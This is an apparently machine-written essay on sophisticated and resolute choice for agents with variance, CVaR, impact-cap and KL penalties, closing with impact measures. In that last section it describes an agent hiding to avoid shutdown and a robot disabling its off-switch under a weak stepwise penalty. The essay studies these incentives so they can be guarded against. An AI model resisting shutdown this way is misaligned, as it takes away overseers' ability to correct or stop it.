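# Resolute and sophisticated choice for agents with penalised or satisficing objectives

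## Decision trees, plans and exploitation

Sophisticated choice and resolute choice are two rules for an agent that makes a series of decisions and whose later preferences may conflict with its initial plan. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later do and picks the best course given that prediction, restricting its later options if necessary. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even at a step where it would otherwise choose differently. Economists and philosophers developed both rules for people, beginning in the 1950s with the example of a consumer who plans to save but later spends.

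The rules matter for artificial agents because several proposals for safer AI change the agent's objective in ways that can also lead it to depart from its plan. An agent may lose reward for side effects or for risk. It may accept an outcome that is good enough instead of seeking the best (satisficing), or leave some pairs of options unranked. Some of these objectives, though not all, violate the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference. An agent that violates them may pay for something it could have had for free. There are three broad responses: the agent can stick to its plan, it can predict when it would depart from the plan and restrict its options in advance, or its designers can give it preferences that satisfy the axioms.

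### Expected utility and its four axioms

Expected utility theory is the theory that an agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states it as follows. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, and a prospect is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Write p_X(o) for the probability of outcome o under prospect X, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome, a real number. The agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

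Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where both sums run over all possible outcomes. The formula leaves the agent free to care about anything at all, since u can be any function. What it fixes is how probability enters: each outcome counts in strict proportion to its probability, whatever else might have happened instead.

For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a function u exists:

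- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X to Y when both are mixed, at the same odds, with the same third prospect Z.
- Continuity: an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

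Preferences that violate these axioms are easy to find. A person violates Completeness if they have no preference between an apple and an orange but are not indifferent either. Continuity fails for someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

Most of the trouble between plans and choices under risk starts with violations of Independence. In another of Gustafsson's cases, you prefer $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because you do not want to risk ending up with nothing. You also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because you now risk getting nothing either way and may as well go for the bigger prize. Each preference looks sensible by itself, but together they violate Independence, because the second pair of gambles is just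 the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both.

Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* interprets the Independence axiom in terms of timing, using the example of a coin toss. One side of the coin gives the agent a fixed prize, and the other lets it choose between two lotteries. An agent that satisfies Independence makes the same choice whether it has to choose before the toss or after. An agent that violates the axiom may choose one lottery beforehand and want the other once the coin has landed.

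### Trees, plans and four ways of choosing

A decision tree is a diagram of the agent's choices and chance events in the order they occur. By convention, squares mark choices, circles mark chance events, and the tips of the branches are outcomes. A plan specifies what to choose at every point the agent may reach while following it. A plan traces a single path if the tree has no chance events; otherwise it contains conditions, such as "if the coin lands tails, take B".

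The simplest decision tree in this literature comes from the economist Peter Hammond, and Lotito retells it. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The best outcome is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, the next best is never to take it, and the worst is to become an addict. The person chooses once before the first dose and again after it. By the second choice the person is already addicted, which means they prefer continuing to stopping. Such an agent is time-inconsistent because its later self ranks the remaining plans differently from its earlier self.

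What happens next depends on how the person chooses. A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one. A naive agent surveys whole plans and starts on the one that now looks best, without asking whether they will keep to it. (Many writers use the two names interchangeably; Gustafsson keeps them apart.) Either way, the person takes the drug, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the end of the tree. They see that they would carry on after the first dose, so they rule out "take it and stop", compare addiction with abstinence, and abstain. A resolute agent takes the drug, resolves to stop, and does so, although at that moment they would rather not.

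In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) studied consumers whose tastes change over time. He contrasted those who fail to notice the change with those who adopt only plans they will follow, and called the second policy consistent planning. Hammond renamed it sophisticated choice in 1976 and extended it beyond consumer theory. The philosopher Edward McClennen later added resolute choice as a rival to it.

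A sophisticated agent can choose among the plans its later self will want to follow, but it can sometimes also change what its later self is able to do. The standard example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for good. In the decision tree described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, his favourite outcome is to sail past unbound and continue home. Since he is certain he would not continue, he must choose between a life with the sirens and a somewhat humiliating voyage tied to the mast, and he orders the crew to tie him up. This is an example of precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options so that one will follow a plan. Precommitment usually has a drawback, which for Ulysses is discomfort and shame.

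The usual kind of backward reasoning rests on a principle called separability, which says that the right choice at a point in a tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Past intentions, forgone opportunities and chance outcomes that did not occur do not matter in themselves. An agent violates separability if it follows a plan against its present preference only because it adopted the plan earlier. Whether this is a fault is one of the main points in dispute.

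The examples of addicts and of Ulysses and the sirens are misleading in one respect, because the chooser's tastes change between the first choice and the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats Ulysses as outside the proper scope of resolute choice, whose defenders mostly want to defend preferences that violate Independence. An agent with such preferences can apply the same formula throughout and still make a later choice that departs from its plan.

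### Paying for what was free

The usual way to show that something is wrong with a set of preferences is to build a money pump, a sequence of offers, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for what it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's version of the oldest example, a professor in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A because it pays much more, prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C for the prestige, and prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, so after trading A for C, C for B and B for A, the professor has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

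The words "known in advance" in the definition exclude many apparent pumps. Anyone can lose money to someone who knows more than they do, and such a loss need not show a fault in their preferences. An agent that knows the offers in advance can also plan around them. Suppose the professor knows there will be exactly three offers, C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and that only the last carries a fee. Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that they would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A minus the fee. They prefer C to that, so they take C, refuse B and pay nothing.

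So foresight defeats this pump, but a pump can still work if the payment comes first. In another of Gustafsson's trees, the professor may pay a small fee at once to keep A and hear no more offers. If they decline, the dean offers B in exchange for A, and if they decline that too, C in exchange for A. At the last step the professor would take C, so the step before is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. Since the professor prefers A to B by more than the fee, their foresight leads them to pay for the contract they already had.

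### An agent that penalises variance

The professor has cyclic preferences, which few designers would build into an agent on purpose. They are more likely to build in risk aversion. Suppose an agent values any gamble at its mean minus 0.2 times its variance (the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean). The agent faces a fair coin toss. On heads, it gets 12. On tails, it chooses between A, which gives 4 for certain, and B, which gives 8 or 2 with equal probability.

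Once the coin has landed tails, A has no variance and is worth 4.0. B has a mean of 5, and both its results lie 3 away from that mean, so its variance is 9 and its value is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. The agent therefore prefers A.

Before the toss, the agent compares plans. "A if tails" gives 12 or 4 at even odds. Its mean is 8 and its variance is 16, so its value is 8 − 3.2 = 4.80. "B if tails" gives 12 with probability one half, and 8 and 2 with probability one quarter each. Its mean is 8.5 and its variance is 16.75, so its value is 8.5 − 3.35 = 5.15, and the agent prefers it to "A if tails".

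The agent uses the same formula throughout, but B adds more variance after tails than it does before the toss. A plan's variance is the average variance within its branches plus the variance between the branches' means. Under "A if tails", the first part is zero and the second is 16, because the branches are worth 12 and 4. Under "B if tails", the first part rises to 4.5 (half of 9), but the second falls to 12.25, because B's mean of 5 is closer to 12 than A's 4 is. Choosing B therefore increases the plan's variance by only 0.75, which adds 0.15 to the penalty, and raises the mean by 0.5. After tails, only one branch remains, so B's full variance of 9 counts. The penalty is then 1.8, for a gain of 1 in mean.

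An expected utility maximiser cannot get into this position. It values a plan at ½u(12) plus half the expected utility of whatever it takes on tails, so the heads branch adds the same amount to both plans and their ranking is the same before and after the toss. With the variance penalty, the two rankings can differ because variance contains the square of the mean, which is not linear in the probabilities. The penalised agent prefers A to B but prefers an even mixture of B and 12 to an even mixture of A and 12, which violates the Independence axiom.

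In the tree's last option, the agent can pay 0.2 before the toss to lock in B, which removes its choice on tails. The fee lowers every result by 0.2 and does not change the variance, so the locked plan is worth 5.15 − 0.2 = 4.95.

The naive agent looks over the three plans, sees values of 5.15, 4.95 and 4.80, and sets out on the first. Why pay to be held to something it means to do anyway? Then the coin lands tails, it prefers A, and it takes A. The gamble it has really been running is 12 or 4, which it ranked last. (A myopic agent that gets B by default goes the same way. It refuses to pay for what it already holds, and after tails it swaps B for A.)

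The sophisticated agent reasons backward from the end of the tree. It predicts that it will take A on tails, so it faces a gamble worth 4.80 if it keeps its money and one worth 4.95 if it pays. It therefore pays, and it would have paid any fee below 0.35, the full difference between the two unlocked plans.

The resolute agent adopts the plan "B if tails", pays nothing, and takes B when tails comes up, even though B is then worth 3.2 to it and A is worth 4.0.

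| Way of choosing | Fee | Result on heads | Result on tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | none | 12 | 4 | 4.80 |
| Sophisticated | 0.2 | 11.8 | 7.8 or 1.8 | 4.95 |
| Resolute | none | 12 | 8 or 2 | 5.15 |

The sophisticated agent ends 0.2 worse off than the resolute one in every case, whether the coin lands heads, or lands tails and B turns out well or badly. This is a stronger result than doing worse on average or by a contested measure of risk. The tree has the same form as a pump that Gustafsson uses in *Money-Pump Arguments* to build a general argument for Independence.

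In this tree, the naive agent ends with 4 on tails where the resolute agent gets 8 or 2, so it sometimes comes out ahead, and nobody has taken a sure profit from it. A small change to the offers makes a sure profit possible. The agent now starts with "A if tails", and a trader offers to exchange this for "B if tails" at a price of 0.2. If the coin lands tails, the trader then offers A back for a further 0.5. The naive agent takes the first offer, because 4.95 beats 4.80 and it intends to keep B. On tails it holds B less 0.2, worth 3.0, and the second offer would leave it with 3.3 for sure, so it accepts again. It ends with 11.8 or 3.3, where refusing both offers would have given it 12 or 4. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch back to A, so it refuses the first exchange. The resolute agent buys B and keeps it. Foresight therefore protects the variance-penalising agent from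 this cruder trader, but it cannot get the agent B for free.

Whether the sophisticated agent wastes the 0.2 depends on whether it could have followed the plan "B if tails, no fee". The case against the agent assumes that it could. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a plan is available at a point if the agent can intentionally follow it from there, and Gustafsson stipulates, as part of the description of every pump, that all the plans in the tree are available in this sense. Nothing external stops the agent from taking B when the coin lands tails, but it prefers A at that point and knows beforehand that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that choosing against one's own all-things-considered preference even makes sense, since a preference that does not guide choice hardly deserves the name. If the agent can follow the free plan, it has wasted 0.2. If it cannot, paying 0.2 was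 the only way to get B, and the resolute agent in the last row of the table is impossible.

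## Which penalties conflict with expected utility theory

Whether an agent can follow a plan against its own preference matters only if its preferences can come to conflict with its plans. Many penalties never cause such a conflict; that depends on what the agent computes the penalty from. A penalty computed from what actually happens can be included in the agent's utility function, but this is usually impossible for a penalty computed from the whole range of things that might happen.

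### Penalties on outcomes and histories

Write h for a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and everything that happens to it until the tree ends. Let R(h) be the reward for that history, C(h) an impact penalty (a charge for side effects), and λ the weight of the penalty. A plan gives each history a probability p(h), and the agent ranks plans by expected reward minus expected penalty:

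Σ p(h) · R(h) − λ Σ p(h) · C(h) = Σ p(h) · [R(h) − λC(h)].

The right-hand side is an expected utility, with u(h) = R(h) − λC(h). C can have any shape. For example, it may be zero up to some threshold and very large above it, or the square of the number of objects the agent has moved. The sum is still linear in the probabilities, so the agent satisfies the axioms.

To see why such an agent keeps to its plans, suppose that a chance event sends it into branch j with probability q_j. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, regroups the sum by branches:

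Σ p(h) · u(h) = Σ q_j · [expected utility within branch j].

Each bracket contains only what can happen inside its own branch. The best plan therefore makes every bracket as large as possible, and this is also what the agent will want once it is in the branch. Ties aside, the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents all act alike. So does the myopic agent, as long as it values each option at the best result the option can still lead to. (If it ignores later choices altogether, it can miss a plan that pays off only at the second step, but that is shortsightedness and not a change of ranking.)

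The argument assumes that the agent remembers its history. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of objects moved, and the agent has moved three. A fourth raises the penalty from 9 to 16 and so costs 7. An agent that has lost count will think it costs 1, and may move objects that its plan told it to leave alone. The usual remedy is to make the running total part of the state the agent observes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, do this for general utility functions by adding the reward accumulated so far and the current discount factor to the state. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment with chance events.)

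The argument also assumes that u stays the same throughout. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) study a general objective that adds a function of the expected final state to an ordinary expected payoff. This objective can be time-inconsistent if its terms depend on when and where the agent evaluates its plan. An impact penalty has this dependence if its baseline, the state against which the agent measures change, moves with the agent. Inconsistency also arises if the added function is not linear in the expectation, as is the case when the objective includes variance.

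### Penalties on the spread of outcomes

No single history has a variance. Only a probability distribution over histories does, so a variance penalty cannot be a term in u(h). In the coin-toss tree above, with 12 on heads and a choice on tails between A (4 for certain) and B (8 or 2 at even odds), the variance-penalising agent planned B but took A. The general formula behind this reversal is the law of total variance:

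Var(X) = E[Var(X | branch)] + Var(E[X | branch]).

The average variance within branches splits up just as expected utility does. The variance between the branches' means does not, because it compares the branches with one another. Suppose tails has probability p and leads to an option with mean m and variance v, while heads has mean M. Leaving out whatever is the same for all options on tails, and dividing by p, the agent ranks those options before the toss by

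m − λv − λ(1 − p)(M − m)²,

and after tails by m − λv alone. The extra term contains M, which the agent can get only if the coin lands heads. With the numbers of the tree, the agent plans to take B if the heads prize is above 8.5 and A if it is below. Raising that prize from 8 to 9 therefore changes what the agent plans to do on tails, when the prize will be out of reach. Once tails has come up, it takes A whatever the prize was. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, put it, the conditional variance "spoils the iterated-expectations property", the rule that today's expectation equals the expectation of tomorrow's.

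A variance penalty also has a cruder fault, because it penalises outcomes above the mean as well as those below it. If this agent is offered a free coin toss that pays 100 or nothing, the mean is 50 and the variance is 2,500. With a penalty of 0.2 times the variance, the agent values the toss at 50 − 500 = −450 and declines it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids that fault. At level α, it is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. Take α = ½ in the same tree. Before the toss, the worst half of the cases is exactly the tails branch, so "A if tails" is worth 4 and "B if tails" is worth 5. After tails, the worst half of B's results is a payment of 2, while A still gives 4. The agent therefore plans B and takes A, just as the variance-penalising agent does. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (2025) points out the same problem in reinforcement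 learning, where an agent learns from rewards: the policy it describes as optimal at one time may no longer be optimal later. (A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states.)

An agent that looks only at the worst case does better. It values "A if tails" at 4 and "B if tails" at 2, and it still prefers A after the toss. But the worst-case rule violates the Independence and Continuity axioms. It violates Independence because the agent becomes indifferent between any two prospects once each is mixed with a sufficiently bad third one. It violates Continuity because the agent rejects any chance of a disaster, however small.

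The indifference can also lead the agent to abandon its plan. If heads pays 0, both plans have a worst case of 0, so the agent may adopt "B if tails". After tails, it strictly prefers A. A trader could exchange its A for B at no charge before the toss, then charge 0.5 to reverse the exchange after tails. More generally, Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that even when a risk measure can be broken down into steps, an optimal policy may not be time-consistent unless the measure at each step is strictly monotone, meaning that an improvement in any possible result always improves the overall evaluation. For the same reason, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes between consistent preferences and a consistent policy. Consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique.

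### Risk aversion that keeps its plans

Risk aversion as such is compatible with all the axioms. An agent with the exponential utility function u(x) = −e^(−γx), where γ is positive, dislikes risk and maximises expected utility. The sure amount it would accept in place of a gamble X is

−(1/γ) · ln E[e^(−γX)],

which for small γ is close to the mean minus γ/2 times the variance. A penalty of 0.2 times the variance thus corresponds to γ = 0.4. With that value, the agent in the coin-toss tree values A at 4.00 and B at 3.52 after tails. Before the toss, it values "A if tails" at 5.63 and "B if tails" at 5.17. It prefers A both times.

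Suppose a risk measure never falls when losses rise, goes up by exactly m when the agent adds a sure loss of m, treats every possible loss as some risk, and depends only on the probability distribution of the final result. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that such a measure is time-consistent only if it belongs to the exponential family, which includes the plain expectation and the worst case as limits. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer had proved this for infinitely many periods, and the new proof needs only two. CVaR meets all the conditions but is not in the family, so it is not time-consistent, as its failure in the coin-toss tree illustrates.

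An agent can keep its plans with any utility function of the final total, as the regrouping by branches showed, so the theorem does not restrict risk-averse agents to exponential utility. Most other utility functions fall outside the theorem because a sure gain or loss changes how the agent feels about the remaining risk, so it has to remember its running total. An agent with exponential utility does not need to track that total. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that exponential utility is attractive in practice because an algorithm can solve the problem backwards, state by state, much as it does for ordinary expected reward. They add that practitioners still tend to prefer measures such as CVaR because γ is hard to interpret.

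Discounting complicates even the exponential case. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from earlier work, the agent repeatedly chooses between a bold gamble, which pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a cautious one, which pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. Each round counts a quarter as much as the round before, and γ is 1. The best plan is to choose the cautious gamble in the first round and the bold one in every later round, because the later stakes are too small for the risk to matter much. But if the agent restarts the discounting at the second round, that round's stakes count in full and it chooses the cautious gamble again. To follow the original plan, it must remember how much time has passed, which is another form of the memory condition.

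A designer who wants CVaR and consistent plans can apply the measure one step at a time, starting from the end of the tree. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states that, under its conditions, any time-consistent measure must have this recursive form. In the coin-toss tree, step-by-step CVaR values A at 4 and B at 2 after tails. Before the toss, it takes the worst half of 12 and 4 for the plan to choose A, and of 12 and 2 for the plan to choose B, so the two plans are also worth 4 and 2. The agent therefore plans to choose A and still chooses it after tails.

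The drawback of step-by-step CVaR is that the value of a gamble depends on when the agent learns the result. Take the gamble "12 with probability one half, 8 or 2 with probability one quarter each". If the agent hears the result all at once, CVaR values the gamble at 5. If it first hears whether it has won 12 and only later whether it gets 8 or 2, step-by-step CVaR values it at 2. The agent would therefore pay up to 3 to hear the result all at once, and would then hold the same gamble minus the fee. Unless it cares about the timing of news for its own sake, it gains nothing from paying. Jaffray counts paying to avoid information among the clear signs of a dominated strategy, one that some other available strategy beats whatever happens. Time consistency alone therefore does not protect an agent from waste.

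### Caps on expected impact

Designers may prefer to cap an agent's expected impact rather than penalise it. The agent then maximises its reward subject to that limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. An example by Moshe Haviv, analysed in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011), shows that such a cap can conflict with expected utility theory, even though expected impact is linear in the probabilities.

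Under the cap, the agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time, in expectation, in certain bad states. It goes with equal probability either to a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states, or to a junction. At the junction, option a earns $10 per step with at most 5% of the time in bad states, and option b earns $20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states.

At the start, planning b gives an expected share of time in bad states of ½ · 20% + ½ · 10% = 15%. This is over the 12.5% cap, so the agent plans a. If it reaches the junction and solves the problem again with the same cap, b's expected share is 10%, which is under the cap, and b earns more, so the agent takes b. Both calculations respect the cap, but the agent's expected share, calculated from the start, is 15%. The reversal also violates Independence, because the agent prefers b to a on their own but prefers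 a to b when each is mixed at even odds with the bad region.

Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains optimal at the junction if the agent replaces the cap with what is left of it. The bad region uses up more than its share of the cap, so only 5% remains and b is ruled out. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) builds this update into the state by adding a variable that tracks the remaining constraint.

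Carrying the remainder forward can also loosen the cap, sometimes absurdly. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 30%, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. If they lose, they live prudently and are broke 20% of the time. The unused 10 percentage points are multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε and added to the 30% limit for the winning branch. With ε = 0.01, that limit becomes 1,020%, which rules out nothing, so the optimal plan after a win is to squander everything. This is a serious defect in an impact cap, because an agent that must limit only its *expected* impact may plan enormous impact in any branch that is improbable enough.

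Haviv suggested requiring the agent to satisfy the cap on every path. This removes the lottery problem, but in the first example it leaves no permissible plan, because the bad region breaks the cap whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose applying the constraint only to what the agent's decision can still affect. The agent would then plan from the start to take b at the junction, and would do so when it got there. This is consistent but gives up the overall limit of 12.5%.

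A cap that applies anew in every state can stop an agent from learning a stable policy. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) give an agent two possible moves, left and right, and a limit of 0.85 on its probability of failure. Moving left is quicker but riskier. If the agent's policy is to move right, moving left once and right from then on has a failure probability of about 0.82, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to always moving left. That policy has a failure probability of about 0.89, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. They solve this by changing the constraint from state to state to fit the policy the agent is following.

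Replacing the cap with a fixed penalty avoids these reversals. In Haviv's example, any penalty above $200 per visit to a bad state makes a better than b, both at the start and at the junction. Reward minus this penalty is a function of the history, so the agent again maximises expected utility. However, the designer loses the cap's guarantee, because in a different environment the same penalty may allow more impact than the cap would have.

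### Penalties for diverging from a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the model they started from. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π, a reference policy π_ref and a response y, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π. This looks like the variance penalty, since it depends on the policy's whole probability distribution and is not linear in it. One might expect the same reversals.

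They do not occur, because of the chain rule for KL divergence. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves in full, the divergence between two such policies is the sum over steps of the expected divergence at each step:

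KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t E[KL(π(· | y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | y_<t))],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before step t. The penalty on what comes next depends only on the text so far and on how the model continues from there. Responses that the model might have begun differently do not enter into it.

The best policy therefore solves a separate problem at each point s in the text. Let Q(s, a) be the value of adding token a and continuing optimally, before subtracting the penalty for choosing a, and let β be the weight of the penalty. *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows that the problem at each s has a unique solution, which takes the form

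π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/β).

Suppose a reference model begins with "yes" or "no" equally often, and after "no" gives reason A or reason B equally often. Reason A earns a reward of 1 and reason B earns 0, with β = 1. After "no", the best policy gives reason A with odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the time. The reward for "yes" changes how often the model begins with "no", but not the odds of each reason after it. In the coin-toss tree, by contrast, the prize on heads changed what the variance-penalising agent planned to do on tails.

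The KL penalty can violate Independence when the agent randomises its own choices, but not when the randomness comes from chance events in the environment that have the same probabilities under both policies. Those probabilities cancel in the ratio π/π_ref, so each chance branch counts in proportion to its probability, as the axiom requires. For the agent's own choices, suppose a reference model gives two answers equally often and one of them earns slightly more reward. Always giving the better answer incurs a penalty of β · ln 2, while choosing evenly at random incurs none. The agent may prefer the better answer to the worse one and still prefer an even mixture of the two to either, which an expected utility maximiser never does. This violation does not make the agent abandon its plans.

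The result holds only while β and the reference policy stay fixed. Resetting the reference midway would work like a moving baseline, and a cap on total divergence would bring back the problem of the unspent remainder. The step-by-step penalties must also add up to the penalty on the whole response. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that they do if both calculations use the same token probabilities and rule for ending a response.

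Training can still be myopic, even though the objective itself gives the model no reason to depart from its plan. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular implementation that computes a divergence for each token and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the adjustment treats the earlier tokens as fixed, it leaves out the effect of an early token on later divergence.

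The table assumes that an agent that solves its problem again midway keeps the same objective.

| Objective | Axiom broken | Are plans time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus a penalty on outcomes or histories | None | Yes, if the agent remembers its history and the baseline stays fixed |
| Exponential utility | None | Yes; with discounting, the agent must also track elapsed time |
| Mean minus variance | Independence | No |
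| CVaR of the final result | Independence | No |
| CVaR applied step by step | Independence; the value of a gamble also depends on when its result arrives | Yes, except where ties arise |
| Worst case | Independence and Continuity | Yes, except where ties arise |
| Reward under a cap on expected impact | Independence and Continuity | No, unless the agent carries forward what is left of the cap |
| Reward minus a KL penalty | None for chance events; Independence for the agent's own randomising | Yes, if the reference policy and β stay fixed |

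## Impact penalties and the incentive to remove one's own options

An impact penalty that depends only on what happens should leave an agent's plans intact, as other penalties on histories do. The best-known impact penalties are harder to classify because they depend on changes in what the agent *could* do, including things it does not intend to do. An agent can sometimes reduce such a penalty by disabling one of its own moves.

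### Charging for changes in ability

A designer who wants to penalise a factory robot's side effects one by one has to think of them all in advance: spilt paint, broken vases, injured workers. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a general substitute called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which need have nothing to do with the task. Write Q_i(s, a) for the largest discounted total of R_i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever was best for R_i. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

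Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

The division stops the units of the auxiliary rewards from mattering. (It assumes that those rewards are positive.)

The auxiliary functions can be random. The idea is that losing the ability to pursue one goal tends to make an agent less able to pursue others. A robot that breaks a machine, for example, is worse placed for almost any goal that involves the machine, including the one the designer should have specified. In small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, five random functions were enough for Turner and colleagues' agent to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate permanently into a corner. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random function was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complex setting.

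The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1. Finishing is worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so an agent with such a λ never finishes.

Relative reachability is an earlier measure, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define in terms of the states an agent can still get to. If N is the number of steps from state x to state y under policy π, the reachability of y from x is

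Reach(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

with γ between 0 and 1. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, smaller the further away y is, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. It is the average loss of reachability over all states.

A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so further damage adds nothing. An agent that has broken one vase could break a hundred for the same penalty. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a box blocks the way, and whichever way the agent pushes it, the agent cannot restore the box's original position exactly. This penalty is therefore at its maximum after any push. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing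 the box into a corner, since that puts more states out of reach.

Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well. Turner and colleagues include gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent would be switched off by doing nothing, but hides in the factory instead, it can still pursue every auxiliary goal. That counts as a gain relative to shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

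### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging performance. Doing nothing may therefore be a sensible baseline even when it would be a terrible way to behave.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to interfere when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt restaurant, where a dish of sushi is moving towards a customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt.

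A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can also give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

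The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at just that step. The formula for attainable utility preservation uses this baseline. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, at the step when it does so, and has no reason to put it back.

In its simple form, however, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a robot will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing at the first step is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the second. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have made it 250. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which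 simulates the agent doing nothing for further steps after either choice and then compares the results.

Rollouts can still leave an agent with no incentive to prevent an accident it has set in motion. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, describes a self-driving car that accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. The rollout penalises the car for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, it will run over the pedestrian by default, so braking would not reduce the penalty and might itself count as impact. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the car would brake, because stopping brings the world closer to one in which it never set off.

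Designers sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. For example, a robot that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Vika suggests keeping the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, and using the task reward to prevent bad cases of offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact rather than for rescuing it. This baseline depends on the time elapsed since the start, so the agent has to track that time, as a discounting agent with exponential utility does.

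I doubt that any baseline is safe everywhere. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that reversing an old change can do serious harm when people have since made decisions that rely on it. They also point out that a car entering a bend will crash if it does nothing.

### The robot that blocks its own way

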